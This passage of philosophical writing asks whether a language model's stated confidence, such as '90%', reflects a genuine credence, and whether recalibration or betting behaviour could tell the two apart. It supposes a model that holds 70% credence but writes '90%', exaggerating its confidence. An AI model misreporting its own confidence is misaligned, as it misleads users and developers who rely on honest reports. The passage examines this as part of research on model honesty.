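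Some researchers avoid the question. *Martingale Score* (2025) has a second model read the reasoning and score how strongly it supports a claim, and calls the score an "expressed belief". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that the outputs have no literal meaning because models lack the necessary intentions. On this view, "70%" could still be useful. Hofweber and colleagues point out that tracks in the snow carry information about wildlife even though snow has no knowledge.

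Recalibration turns "90%" into 70% because answers with that label were right 70% of the time, and it would work equally well if the label were a colour. So it can't reveal the model's credence. A model that writes "90%" and is right 70% of the time might hold a credence of 0.9 and be overconfident, or hold a credence of 0.7 and exaggerate. We might be able to tell which from its choices, such as whether it accepts bets that make sense only at 90%.

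This makes no difference to someone deciding which answers to check, but it matters to developers who want honest models. Keeling and Street cite that aim as evidence that researchers mean their talk of credences literally. Training both models to write "70%" would make both calibrated, but only the second would be reporting its credence accurately, unless the training had also changed the first model's credence.
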